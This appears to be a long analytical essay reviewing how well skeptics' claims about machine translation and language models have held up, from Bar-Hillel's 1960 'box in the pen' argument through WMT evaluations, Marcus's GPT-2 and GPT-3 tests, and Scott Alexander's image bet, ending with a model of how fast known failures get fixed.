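The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel organized the first international conference on machine translation but later argued against the field's main goal. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, based his argument on a very short story. Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the story then says, "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Any reader with good English picks the enclosure without thinking, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so.

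The usual proposal at the time was to resolve an ambiguous word by looking at the words around it. Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had argued that seeing enough of those words makes the meaning clear. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, who know things that aren't on the page, such as that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. He also compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". The sentences contain the same words, so a program that only checks which words are nearby would choose the writing tool both times.

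His colleagues asked why nobody could simply give the machine this knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical" because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

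Bar-Hillel admitted he didn't know how often such sentences occur and thought they might be rare in some scientific texts. But he argued that if they occur at all, a service that promises human quality needs a post-editor, a person who corrects the machine's output. He also warned against what he called the "80% fallacy", arguing that the last 20% of the problem takes many times as much effort as the first 80%, and that a few percent will never be solved. Brooks makes a similar argument about AI's long tail of special cases.

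Bar-Hillel did believe in partly automated translation. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), his survey that included the argument as an appendix, calls a commercial version "attainable in the near future" in one of its headings. ALPAC's findings six years later suggest that even this was too optimistic.

Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific and technical texts. He said that a small but growing minority thought the field had reached an impasse. Oettinger (1963) broadly agreed with his critique and blamed "over-zealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain for spreading the original goal.

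### What Bar-Hillel got wrong

Bar-Hillel explained why the methods of his day could not avoid the mistake he pointed out. His explanation was correct, since choosing the right meaning of a word often takes knowledge of the world. He also predicted the next few decades much more accurately than IBM had.

Bar-Hillel was wrong about how a machine could acquire that knowledge. He assumed that people would have to write it down, along with rules for drawing inferences from it. Modern systems instead learn from enormous collections of text, and they pick up much about boxes, children and playpens that nobody entered as facts. Levy and Murnane made a similar assumption about the left turn when they looked for rules that a driver could state. Weaver's idea has also worked better than Bar-Hillel expected, because a system that has already learned from billions of words can often tell what a word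 means from the words around it.

In 1960, Bar-Hillel wrote that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not come in the "foreseeable future", and on any reasonable reading he was right. He also made claims using the words "imaginable" and "never", which set no time limit, and those claims have failed. His practical advice, to stop waiting for full automation and use post-editors, did not depend on those stronger claims.

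In *You, human*, Farrell (2024) asked three systems to translate the story into Italian. GPT-4 translated "pen" as "penna", the writing tool. Google Translate and DeepL both used "recinto", an enclosure such as a sheep pen. Farrell, a translator, doesn't think this refutes Bar-Hillel. He considers the sentence ambiguous even for people, since John might live on a farm and playpens are less common than they used to be. In his view, Google Translate and DeepL produced a word for something of a plausible size without any knowledge of sizes.

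The result is hard to interpret. A correct answer doesn't show how the system reached it, and GPT-4's wrong answer may have depended on the prompt. Farrell doesn't give the prompt or say how many times he asked. The sentence is also a poor test now, because it has appeared with its solution in decades of writing about translation, and language models learn from such texts.

Farrell ran his own test with the film *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, which was released in Italy as "Brian di Nazareth". A good translator would restore the original English title, but GPT-4, Google Translate and DeepL all failed to do so. He concludes that if Bar-Hillel was right about inference, no language model will ever be large enough. The example doesn't support such a broad claim, because any film database lists both titles, and a system that can look them up could get around the problem whatever the model's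 size.

### Ernest Davis's simple sentences

Farrell's test covers only one point in time. The best long-term record comes from Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, who from 2016 to 2023 kept a web page of easy sentences that translation programs got wrong. *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (Davis, 2023) reports his March 2023 test of six systems on 20 items, counting variants of the same sentence separately.

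| System | Wrong answers, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Google Translate | 14 of 20 |
| DeepL | 13 of 20 |
| ChatGPT (presumably GPT-3.5) | 13 of 20 |
| Bing Translate | 12 of 20 |
| Systran | 9 of 17 |
| Bing Chat (presumably GPT-4) | 10 errors listed, without a total |

Davis included a sentence if ChatGPT or DeepL got it wrong, or if it was particularly simple and any of the programs got it wrong, so the counts are not error rates for ordinary text. He wrote that nobody should treat the list as a serious benchmark. The selection rule also makes the counts unfair to ChatGPT and DeepL, just as early versions of the page were unfair to Google Translate because they collected its failures.

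One of Davis's sentences is "The mechanic we called to fix the clocks has stopped working." French has different verbs for a person who works and a machine that works. Google Translate, DeepL and Bing Chat chose the right verb, while Systran, Bing Translate and ChatGPT wrote that the mechanic had stopped functioning. When Davis put both nouns in the plural, Google Translate got it wrong too. When he gave the mechanics a clock and a dishwasher to fix, only Bing Chat still got it right. A system that translates one sentence correctly can therefore fail on a slightly different one.

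Another sentence is similar to Bar-Hillel's because the reader has to picture a scene. In the French sentence, Henry sits down between Marie and the stage, so that "sa vue" of the stage is blocked. "Sa" can mean "his" or "her", but here it means "her" because only Marie has someone in front of her. All five systems that Davis could test, including Bing Chat, wrote "his view".

Progress also wasn't steady for every product. In June 2019 DeepL correctly translated "My neighbor is a woman" into French, using the feminine word for "neighbor", but from December 2019 to March 2023 it used the masculine word. Bing Translate got a sentence about buying flowers right in April 2022 and later got it wrong. Companies replace their models to improve the average result, and the translations of some sentences get worse.

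Davis wrote that the best systems had improved steadily but still got plenty of easy sentences wrong. His list is good evidence for both statements but a weak basis for a forecast, because a patient collector can fill a page with mistakes whether a program fails on one easy sentence in ten or one in ten thousand. To predict the next few years, a skeptic would have needed to retest the old sentences on each new system and count how many it still got wrong.

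### Hofstadter on Google Translate

In January 2018 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who later changed his mind about AI, published *The Shallowness of Google Translate* in The Atlantic. One of his tests described a couple who have two of everything: his car and her car, his towels and her towels. A French possessive takes the gender of the thing owned, so both cars are "sa voiture", and a translator has to find another way to show who owns which. Google Translate wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't show that one car is his and the other hers.

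Hofstadter concluded that the program processed text without understanding it. He saw no reason in principle why machines could not one day translate well, even jokes, novels and poems. But he thought this would happen only when machines were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people are, and he believed that was "extremely far away".

Hofstadter was judging one of the best services available in early 2018, since Google had moved its translator to neural networks in 2016. His argument was weak where it inferred from the lack of understanding that machines would not match human translators for a long time. The later evaluations show that they took only about seven years to match professionals on ordinary texts in many languages. Either today's models understand language, and understanding was closer than he thought, or translating such texts never required it. He could still reply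 that he had jokes, novels and poems in mind, for which there is much less evidence.

### The dispute over human parity

Two months after Hofstadter's essay, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched human translators at translating Chinese news into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give to human and machine translations. Bilingual raters scored the news sentences one at a time, and the system met that definition.

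*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli et al., 2018) repeated the comparison between machine and human translation with professional translators as raters. The raters had no significant preference for the human version when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, but they had one when they saw whole documents. A system that translates each sentence separately can translate the same name in two ways or lose track of whom a pronoun refers to, and a rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice these errors.

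Toral and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that about half of the Chinese test sentences had originally been written in English. This was a problem because translated text tends to be simpler than text that people write from scratch. The human translations were better than the machine translations on sentences first written in Chinese, and expert raters saw a wider gap than non-experts did.

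The critics were right about the evidence, and Microsoft's headline claim was premature. But the faults they found in the test did not establish a limit on what machine translation could do, and neither paper gave a reason to think the gap between machine and human translation would last.

### The 2025 and 2026 evaluations

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) now evaluates systems in a way that meets all three objections. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used texts first written in the source language and gave the systems whole documents. For most language pairs, professional translators marked each error and then scored every passage from 0 to 100. Where the organizers had enough material, they also picked documents they expected to be hard.

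Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. The organizers had a human translation for 15 language pairs, and Gemini matched or beat it in 10. From English into Russian, for example, Gemini scored 83.4 and the human translation 70.5. From English into Chinese, the reverse of Microsoft's direction, several systems beat the human translation, which scored 82.1.

Kocmi and colleagues caution that the human translations were done by professionals but not checked the way a published book or a sworn document would be. The raters' taste may also have affected the scores. One of Gemini's ten results, for English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, means very little. Gemini scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6, and the raters hardly agreed with one another.

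The results for ONLINE-B, a popular online translation service that the organizers don't name, show that a product can be a misleading guide to how well the best system translates.

| From English into | Human translation | Best machine | ONLINE-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 51.8 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 60.2 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 78.0 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 1.7 |
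| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 67.2 |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 90.6 |

In Icelandic, ONLINE-B scored almost 36 points below a human translator, while the best machine scored 10 points below, so someone who judged AI by ONLINE-B would have overestimated the gap. In Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, ONLINE-B was far behind the human translation, while Gemini was slightly ahead of it. Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, says traditional translation engines scored below large language models on every task. That is true of the best language models, but in Serbian ONLINE-B narrowly beat Claude 4.

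For most passages, at least one system produced a nearly perfect translation, but no single system did so reliably. Even the best one often scored below 90. In some language pairs, the systems still made errors in gender choice and agreement, the subject of many of Davis's sentences.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the human scores from the 2026 evaluation and found that human translation from scratch came first overall. But the organizers had human translations for only six of the 16 language pairs in the analysis. In three of those six, English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, people had also beaten every machine in 2025. The overall result is therefore weak evidence about the other ten pairs, or about whether people have regained ground in languages such as Russian.

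These comparisons need human judges because automatic scoring can be badly wrong. FACET, the automated judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), gave human translation from scratch an average rank of only 13.3. In 2025, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100.

### Rarer languages

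The gap between the best and the ordinary systems is especially wide in languages with little text to learn from. Kanojia and colleagues had seven models translate the 2026 test documents and used automatic scores to pick the best version of each. The scoring programs sometimes rated fluent text in the wrong language above a correct translation. For 54 of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, the winning version was in another language, nearly always Russian. For 63 of the 198 that should have been in Belarusian, it was also in another language, in most cases Ukrainian.

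The team then penalized versions in the wrong language. With this penalty, nearly all the chosen Armenian translations came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and human raters could not reliably distinguish their quality from that of translations by the six strongest systems in the evaluation. A user of a small free model and a user of the best model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether AI can translate into Armenian. The evaluation does not show how either model compares with a professional translator, because it included no human translations into Armenian, Kazakh or Belarusian.

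Specialized translation systems can still outperform general-purpose models. In a test of 14 languages presented at the *Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation* (2026), an engine that adapts to a customer's earlier translations did better overall than Gemini Pro, though Gemini Pro did better in six of the languages.

### Literature

Skeptics of machine translation have been most confident about literature. Bar-Hillel wrote in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954) that translating a novel takes imagination, creative ability and some knowledge of the author's life and society. According to Time's *Science* column, he gave up all hope that a machine would ever acceptably translate a real work of literature.

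By score, fiction was the easiest kind of text in the 2025 evaluation. From English into Czech, the best score was 96.1 for fiction and 89.9 for news. But the English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story from a fan-fiction site, which the organizers had not selected for difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues also point out that raters who look for errors may give a high score to a translation that has none but misses the author's voice. The result is good evidence that machines can translate a simple story accurately, but it does not show whether anyone would enjoy reading a machine-translated novel.

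Two examples from the translator Victoria Livingstone, which the blog languagehat (2025) quotes in *More on AI Translation*, illustrate the difference. Years ago Google Translate turned "HIP's asthma program" into Spanish for asthma of the hip, when HIP was a health insurance plan. ChatGPT now gets the phrase right. She also gave ChatGPT a public notice that compared water pollution to rubber duckies, which have a special place in American culture. Its translation was literal and grammatically perfect. But when Livingstone had earlier worked on the notice with a Mexican colleague, the colleague found the literal comparison bizarre, and she recalls that they wrote "toys" instead. A reviewer marking errors might not object to ChatGPT's version.

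### Translators' work

Customers sometimes turn to AI translation before it is clear whether the quality is good enough. In 2025 a British company, GlobeScribe.ai, offered to translate fiction with AI for $100 a book. Farrell thinks the biggest threat to translators is what their clients believe AI can do, which may be exaggerated. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in January 2024, 36% of the translators who replied said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. Members chose whether to reply, so the true shares may be lower. The survey predates the systems that did so well in 2025, so translators were losing work while collectors like Davis could still find plenty of easy sentences that the products got wrong.

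Part of the remaining work is the post-editing that Bar-Hillel recommended, but its value is no longer obvious. In the 2026 evaluation, post-edited translations ranked second when every document was weighted equally, but eighth, behind six participating systems, when every passage was weighted equally. Raters marked fewer errors per passage in post-edited text than in human translation from scratch, 0.81 against 1.22, but slightly more major errors, 0.36 against 0.30. The two groups did not translate exactly the same texts, so the small difference in major errors may be chance. But it fits a warning in Bar-Hillel's 1960 paper that a machine can produce a sentence that is wrong but makes perfect sense, so the post-editor has no reason to correct it.

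## How long did language models' best-known failures last?

Forecasting from a mistake is easier if you know how long similar mistakes have lasted. Davis's list of translation sentences is little help with this, because he chose sentences that the programs of the day got wrong. The record for language models is better because several well-known critics published their exact prompts, which anyone could retest on a newer model.

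### Marcus's questions for GPT-2

In January 2020 OpenAI's best-known language model was GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text to continue whatever passage a user typed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested it on everyday facts and published the results in The Gradient as *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. When he wrote that he had put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For one cookie on each of four plates, it gave "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". It also wrote that someone who grew up in Mykonos, a Greek island, spoke fluent Creole.

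Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of the idea that a machine can learn everything from experience, because it had no built-in grammar or knowledge of space, time or objects. Based on these mistakes, he wrote that the experiment had failed so far and that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches". He did not say how long models of the same kind would keep making such mistakes.

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that it already solved many of the problems Marcus had found. In June 2022, in his post *My Bet*, he published a retest of nine of Marcus's prompts on the latest version of GPT-3. It got five clearly right, including the ones about trophies, cookies and Mykonos. Two answers were debatable and two were wrong. One of the prompts it got wrong said that someone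 had left their keys in a pub and gone home, and the model answered that the keys were in their purse.

One of the debatable answers was that someone from Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish. Alexander defended it because Americans who speak English rarely tell each other that they are fluent in it. When he asked instead for the person's most likely first language, the model answered "English". His rewording is a fair test of whether the model had the knowledge, but a user who typed Marcus's original words would still have got the odd answer.

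### The retests of June 2022

GPT-3 didn't change Marcus's mind. In August 2020, Marcus and Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that the model's understanding of the world was still poor. In one of their examples, GPT-3 was given a story about a thirsty person who drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and it continued, "You are now dead." In another, about a dining table too wide for a doorway, it suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw.

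Alexander also retested six of these prompts, and the newer version gave four good answers. In one, the drinker took a sip to see whether the grape juice had ruined the taste, and in another, the table's legs were removed. Alexander gave half credit for a story about a lawyer who goes to court in a bathing suit, for a total of 4.5 out of six. By his own count, at least two of the nine older prompts and one of the six newer ones still failed, so he exaggerated when he wrote that each failure Marcus reported was corrected within a year or two.

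The six prompts came from a much larger set. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) listed 157 tests of about 80 passages, most of which a colleague had run at two settings. GPT-3 passed 71, failed 70 and gave flawed answers to the other 16. Readers of the magazine article would have seen mostly failures, although the model passed about as many tests as it failed.

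In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) responded to Alexander by running 80 examples through the newer version. They agreed that it gave far fewer bizarre answers, but under strict grading the success rate rose only from 45% to 50%. That difference could be chance, since its margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, even if every test is treated as independent.

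Some answers had got worse. One passage read, "There are six frogs on a log. Two leave, but three join." In 2020 GPT-3 correctly gave the number of frogs as seven, but in 2022 the newer version said five. Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had been "tipping the scales". He had retested only prompts that the older version got wrong, so he could find improvements but not regressions. As with the translation programs, a newer model can be better on average and still get wrong some questions that an older one got right.

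Publishing only a model's failures also makes chance look like progress. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Marcus had noticed this when GPT-2 gave different answers about which language a man from Delphi in Greece most likely spoke: Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic. Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time. If a critic publishes only the questions it got wrong and someone later retests the same model on them, about half of the failures will appear to have been fixed.

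Luck may also explain the result on the frog example. Davis and Marcus ran each example once in 2022, at a setting that allows random variation, and they warned that a rerun would give somewhat different results. They counted only three successes on Alexander's six prompts. They marked the grape juice answer as flawed, although Alexander had received a clearly correct one.

The pseudonymous researcher Gwern, who began testing GPT-3 in June 2020, argued that a bad answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, because a different prompt may elicit it. This is a good rule for judging capability, but Davis and Marcus were closer to measuring reliability, which had improved much less.

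### Claims that text could never be enough

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller went further than Marcus, arguing that a system trained only on text has no way to learn what words mean. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable that two stranded people use to message each other, and it learns to imitate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other, who has only sticks and asks for help. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

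Bender and Koller tried a version of this on GPT-2 by having it continue a survivalist's reply to the plea "Help! I'm being chased by a bear! All I have is these sticks." They printed the first five results it produced. One advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store.

No one set a standard for a good answer to the bear question, so there is no clear date when a model first passed. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, but Bender and Koller could reply that plenty of it is available online. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that the sum was beyond any model trained purely on text. That claim was already out of date when they presented their paper. About two months earlier, in May 2020, GPT-3's creators had reported that it could do some three-digit arithmetic, as Astral Codex Ten notes.

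Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar prediction in a podcast interview in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text explains this and said that even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. In 2019, he had taken the opposite position, dismissing Marcus's arithmetic examples as a quirk of numbers.

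GPT-4 could answer LeCun's question when it came out in March 2023, 14 months after the interview, and earlier models may have been able to as well. It probably hadn't memorized his example, because most of its training text dated from before September 2021. People often write about carrying trays, moving furniture and spilling drinks, and a model can learn from those descriptions that objects move with whatever they are resting on. GPT-4 could also process images, however, so a strict defender of LeCun might not count it as a text-only system.

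### Hofstadter's nonsense questions and his change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender tested GPT-3 differently, by asking it questions that have no sensible answer. Hofstadter reported several of them in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay published by The Economist in June 2022. GPT-3 answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time on October 13, 2017. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" because he thought GPT-3 was unaware of its own ignorance.

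Within days, a user called rictic found that telling GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" if a question was nonsense made a big difference, Willison reports in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. Gwern's guide to GPT-3 also advises users to tell the model not to answer nonsense questions, so the idea wasn't new.

Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He added a third option, "I don't know", for questions that make sense but are hard to answer. GPT-3 chose "I don't know" both when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and when he asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but wasn't reliable.

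The instruction also made the task easier, just as students find more trick questions when they know an exam contains them. A fairer test is whether a model notices nonsense without a warning. ChatGPT reportedly passed that test on Hofstadter and Bender's questions when it launched at the end of November 2022, less than six months after the essay.

Hofstadter thought that systems that also see, hear and act might eventually recognize absurd questions. He did not predict that the failure to recognize them would last longer. He placed consciousness, meaning a system that knows itself as well as people know themselves, "at least decades away", and he asked readers not to hold him to it.

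A year later, in Kim's interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he said that his most basic beliefs about the world were collapsing. He had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. Now he thought they might soon far exceed human intelligence. Part of him said this would take five years and part of him said 20, which means 2028 or 2043, so it is too early to score either date. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014.

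ChatGPT was still producing nonsense when Hofstadter gave the interview. He had recently seen it offer a proof that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which is false for *n* = 1. But he now paid attention to how fast the nonsense was decreasing, whereas in his 2018 essay on translation and 2022 essay on GPT-3 he had mostly described what the systems got wrong at the time.

### Counting letters

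In the summer of 2024, people began asking chatbots how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". The answer is three, but the chatbots often said two. Many users thought that a system that failed at such a simple task couldn't really be reasoning.

The mistake comes from how language models receive text. Software first divides the text into chunks that are often several letters long, and the model has to learn indirectly which letters each chunk contains. Gwern had already documented that this encoding damaged GPT-3's performance on a variety of tasks. The mistake therefore reflected how models process words and was weak evidence about whether they could reason.

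OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, answered the strawberry question correctly. It worked through problems in writing before answering, so it could spell the word out and count. The failure lasted a few months after it became famous, although the underlying weakness was years old. A similar failure appeared in August 2025, when some users of the newly released GPT-5 found that it counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two.

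### The image bet

The best-documented retest of a failure is a bet about AI-generated pictures. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw most things a user asked for, but it often combined them wrongly. If a user asked for an astronaut and a fox, with the fox wearing lipstick, DALL-E 2 might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the ability to combine parts correctly "compositionality".

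Alexander guessed that such problems would go away with "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor replied that they were at the heart of the matter, and that truly solving them might be as hard as building general AI. They bet $100, and Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On June 1, 2025 the best available model would make ten images for each of five descriptions:

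- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five descriptions, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any dispute. DALL-E 2 had gotten none of the five right.

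Three months later, Alexander said he had won the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Readers objected that the pictures weren't accurate enough. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labeling company Surge AI, had his staff judge them, and they accepted only the cat. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

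Forecasters expected Scott Alexander to win soon. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 people forecast whether a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023, and the community's probability was 90%. Users of another prediction market put the probability at 62%.

Chen (2024) announced the result that January in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. DALL-E 3 had passed on two of the five descriptions. Nine of its ten cat images and two of its ten farmer images were right, but no llama had a bell on its tail and no raven had a key. None of Midjourney's 50 images passed. Chen asked his staff to describe the two closest astronaut pictures without showing them the instructions. In one, they saw a fox floating in front of the astronaut, who wasn't holding it. In the other, they saw a cherry or a tongue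 in the fox's mouth instead of lipstick.

The Metaculus forecast had a Brier score of 0.81 and the 62% forecast had 0.38, both worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast always gets. Some users were furious with Chen, but the bet required every detail to be correct, and his method was a sound way to check that. The forecasters were right about the direction of progress but too confident about the date.

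By December 2024 a newer version of Imagen had passed three of the five, in Alexander's own unofficial judgment. On June 1, 2025 ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right on the first attempt. The basketball looked a little orange, as did the rest of the picture, but Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

Alexander's bet was right, but his original guess of a few months was off by more than two years. He had also suggested that DALL-E 3 would come out in a year or two and solve all five problems, but it solved only two. Vitor was wrong about the five descriptions, but he could still defend his broader claim because 4o failed when Alexander asked for one picture with the fox's lipstick, the red basketball, the raven and its key, and a newspaper with a particular headline.

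Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He asked 4o for a row of five figures, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed all four times. He pointed out that the descriptions in the bet had been public for three years, so a company could have trained its model on them. That is possible, but DALL-E 3 got fewer than three of them right after they had been public for nineteen months. Marcus also found that 4o correctly drew a scene that wasn't in the bet, of a scientist in a nightclub holding a frisbee of one color with a basketball of another color on top.

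### Estimating the rate of repair

A retest can be turned into a rough forecast of how long other failures will last. Suppose every failure has the same chance of being fixed in any given month. The share still failing then shrinks by the same proportion each year, in the way that a radioactive substance decays. If a share *s* of the failures remains after *t* years, the yearly rate of repair is

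*r* = −ln(*s*) / *t*

For example, Alexander retested the six GPT-3 prompts 22 months, or 1.83 years, after Marcus and Davis published them. By his grading, 1.5 of the six still failed, so *s* is 0.25. The natural logarithm of 0.25 is −1.39, and dividing 1.39 by 1.83 gives a rate of 0.76 per year. At that rate, half the failures would be gone in ln(2)/0.76 years, or about 11 months. The table gives the same calculation for other retests.

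| Retest | Years | Share still failing | Yearly rate | Years until half are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine GPT-2 prompts, debatable answers accepted | 2.4 | 2 of 9 | 0.62 | 1.1 |
| Nine GPT-2 prompts, debatable answers rejected | 2.4 | 4 of 9 | 0.34 | 2.1 |
| Six GPT-3 prompts, Alexander's grading | 1.8 | 1.5 of 6 | 0.76 | 0.9 |
| Six GPT-3 prompts, Davis and Marcus's grading | 1.8 | 3 of 6 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
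| Five image descriptions, January 2024 | 1.6 | 3 of 5 | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| The full set of GPT-3 tests, net of regressions | 1.8 | 91% of the original share | 0.05 | 14 |

The last row shows how much Davis's objection matters. Failed or flawed answers made up 55% of the full set in 2020 and 50% in 2022, so 91% of the original share remained. Under the same strict grading, the six selected failures disappeared at more than seven times the rate. The full set is the better guide to how often a user will meet a mistake, while the selected failures are more useful for judging whether a particular mistake will still be there in two years, though luck makes their rate of disappearance look too high.

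Other biases also raise the estimate. Companies can fix the answer to a famous question without fixing the general problem. According to *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), the economist Gary Smith suspected OpenAI of hiring people to write good answers. Alexander tried to rule this out by also testing similar questions of his own, and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. Enthusiasts are also more likely to retell stories of failures that went away than of those that persisted.

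Retesting can bias the estimates in the opposite direction, making failures seem to last longer than they did. A retest shows only that a failure ended at some earlier point, possibly much earlier. Many of Marcus's GPT-2 prompts probably worked in 2020, but the table counts their failures as lasting until 2022. Assuming a constant rate can also cause errors in either direction, because easy problems may disappear first or a single new model may fix everything at once. When nothing still fails, as with the image descriptions in June 2025, *s* is zero and the formula gives no finite rate.

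Even so, the method would have been useful in January 2024. Alexander needed one more success from the three remaining descriptions within 17 months. At a rate of 0.32 per year, each had a 37% chance of succeeding in that time. If the three chances were independent, he had a 75% chance of winning. This forecast is more cautious than the 90% Metaculus had given for a much earlier date, and its Brier score would have been 0.06.

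### Lasting failures and new failures

Marcus and Alexander often seem to contradict each other because they are discussing different claims. Alexander's retests are evidence against the claim that a particular failure will persist. In most of his replies, Marcus defends the claim that new failures will always be easy to find.

The first claim has a poor record. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders that Marcus and Davis had found in the previous one, but the later models avoided most of the ones people retested.

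| Failure | Published | First pass on record | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine GPT-2 prompts | January 2020 | At least five by June 2022 | Under 2.5 years for most |
| Six GPT-3 prompts | August 2020 | At least three by June 2022 | Under 2 years for half or more |
| "Three plus five equals" | July 2020 | May 2020 | Already over |
| Advice about a bear | July 2020 | No agreed standard | Unknown |
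| An object on a moving table | January 2022 | March 2023 or earlier | 14 months at most |
| Nonsense questions | June 2022 | November 2022, without a warning | Under 6 months |
| Letters in "strawberry" | Summer 2024 | September 2024 | A few months |
| Five image descriptions | June 2022 | June 2025 | 3 years at most |

The second claim has done much better. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that he wouldn't take the bet because he agreed. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. That August, in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) acknowledged that the model was a big improvement but argued from its answers to 21 new problems that it could not reason. In 2025 Marcus found half a dozen failures in 4o in less than an hour, and he predicted that such failures would still be easy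 to find at the end of 2027.

But "new failures will be easy to find" is a safe prediction, since it can be true even of a system that is improving quickly. It is also true of people. Alexander gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. One child is a tiny sample, but her mistakes don't show that she would never learn to reason. Alexander gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical questions, perhaps beating a ten-year-old.

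The claim matters most for work that nobody checks. A company that wants an AI agent to handle unfamiliar requests unsupervised gains little from knowing that last year's mistakes are gone if this year's are just as frequent. To find out whether they are, someone would have to write new questions of the same difficulty for each model and count the errors, or record how long an expert needs to find one. Marcus's examples suggest that errors have become harder to find. In 2020 he could make the best-known model fail with a question about adding one trophy to two, and by 2025 he was asking for five figures with the wrong number of arms, legs, heads and wheels.

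## Which skeptical claims about language models have held up?

Besides pointing to individual failures, skeptics including Marcus and Brooks have made forecasts about the whole field, many of them with dates.

### "Hitting a wall"

Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the science magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. All of today's leading language models depend on deep learning, which means training large neural networks on examples. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, a pattern known as scaling laws. Marcus replied that the laws were only observations and might stop holding. He thought the field might already be "running into scaling limits", because research on models larger than GPT-3 had found that size helped less with truthfulness, reasoning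 and common sense.

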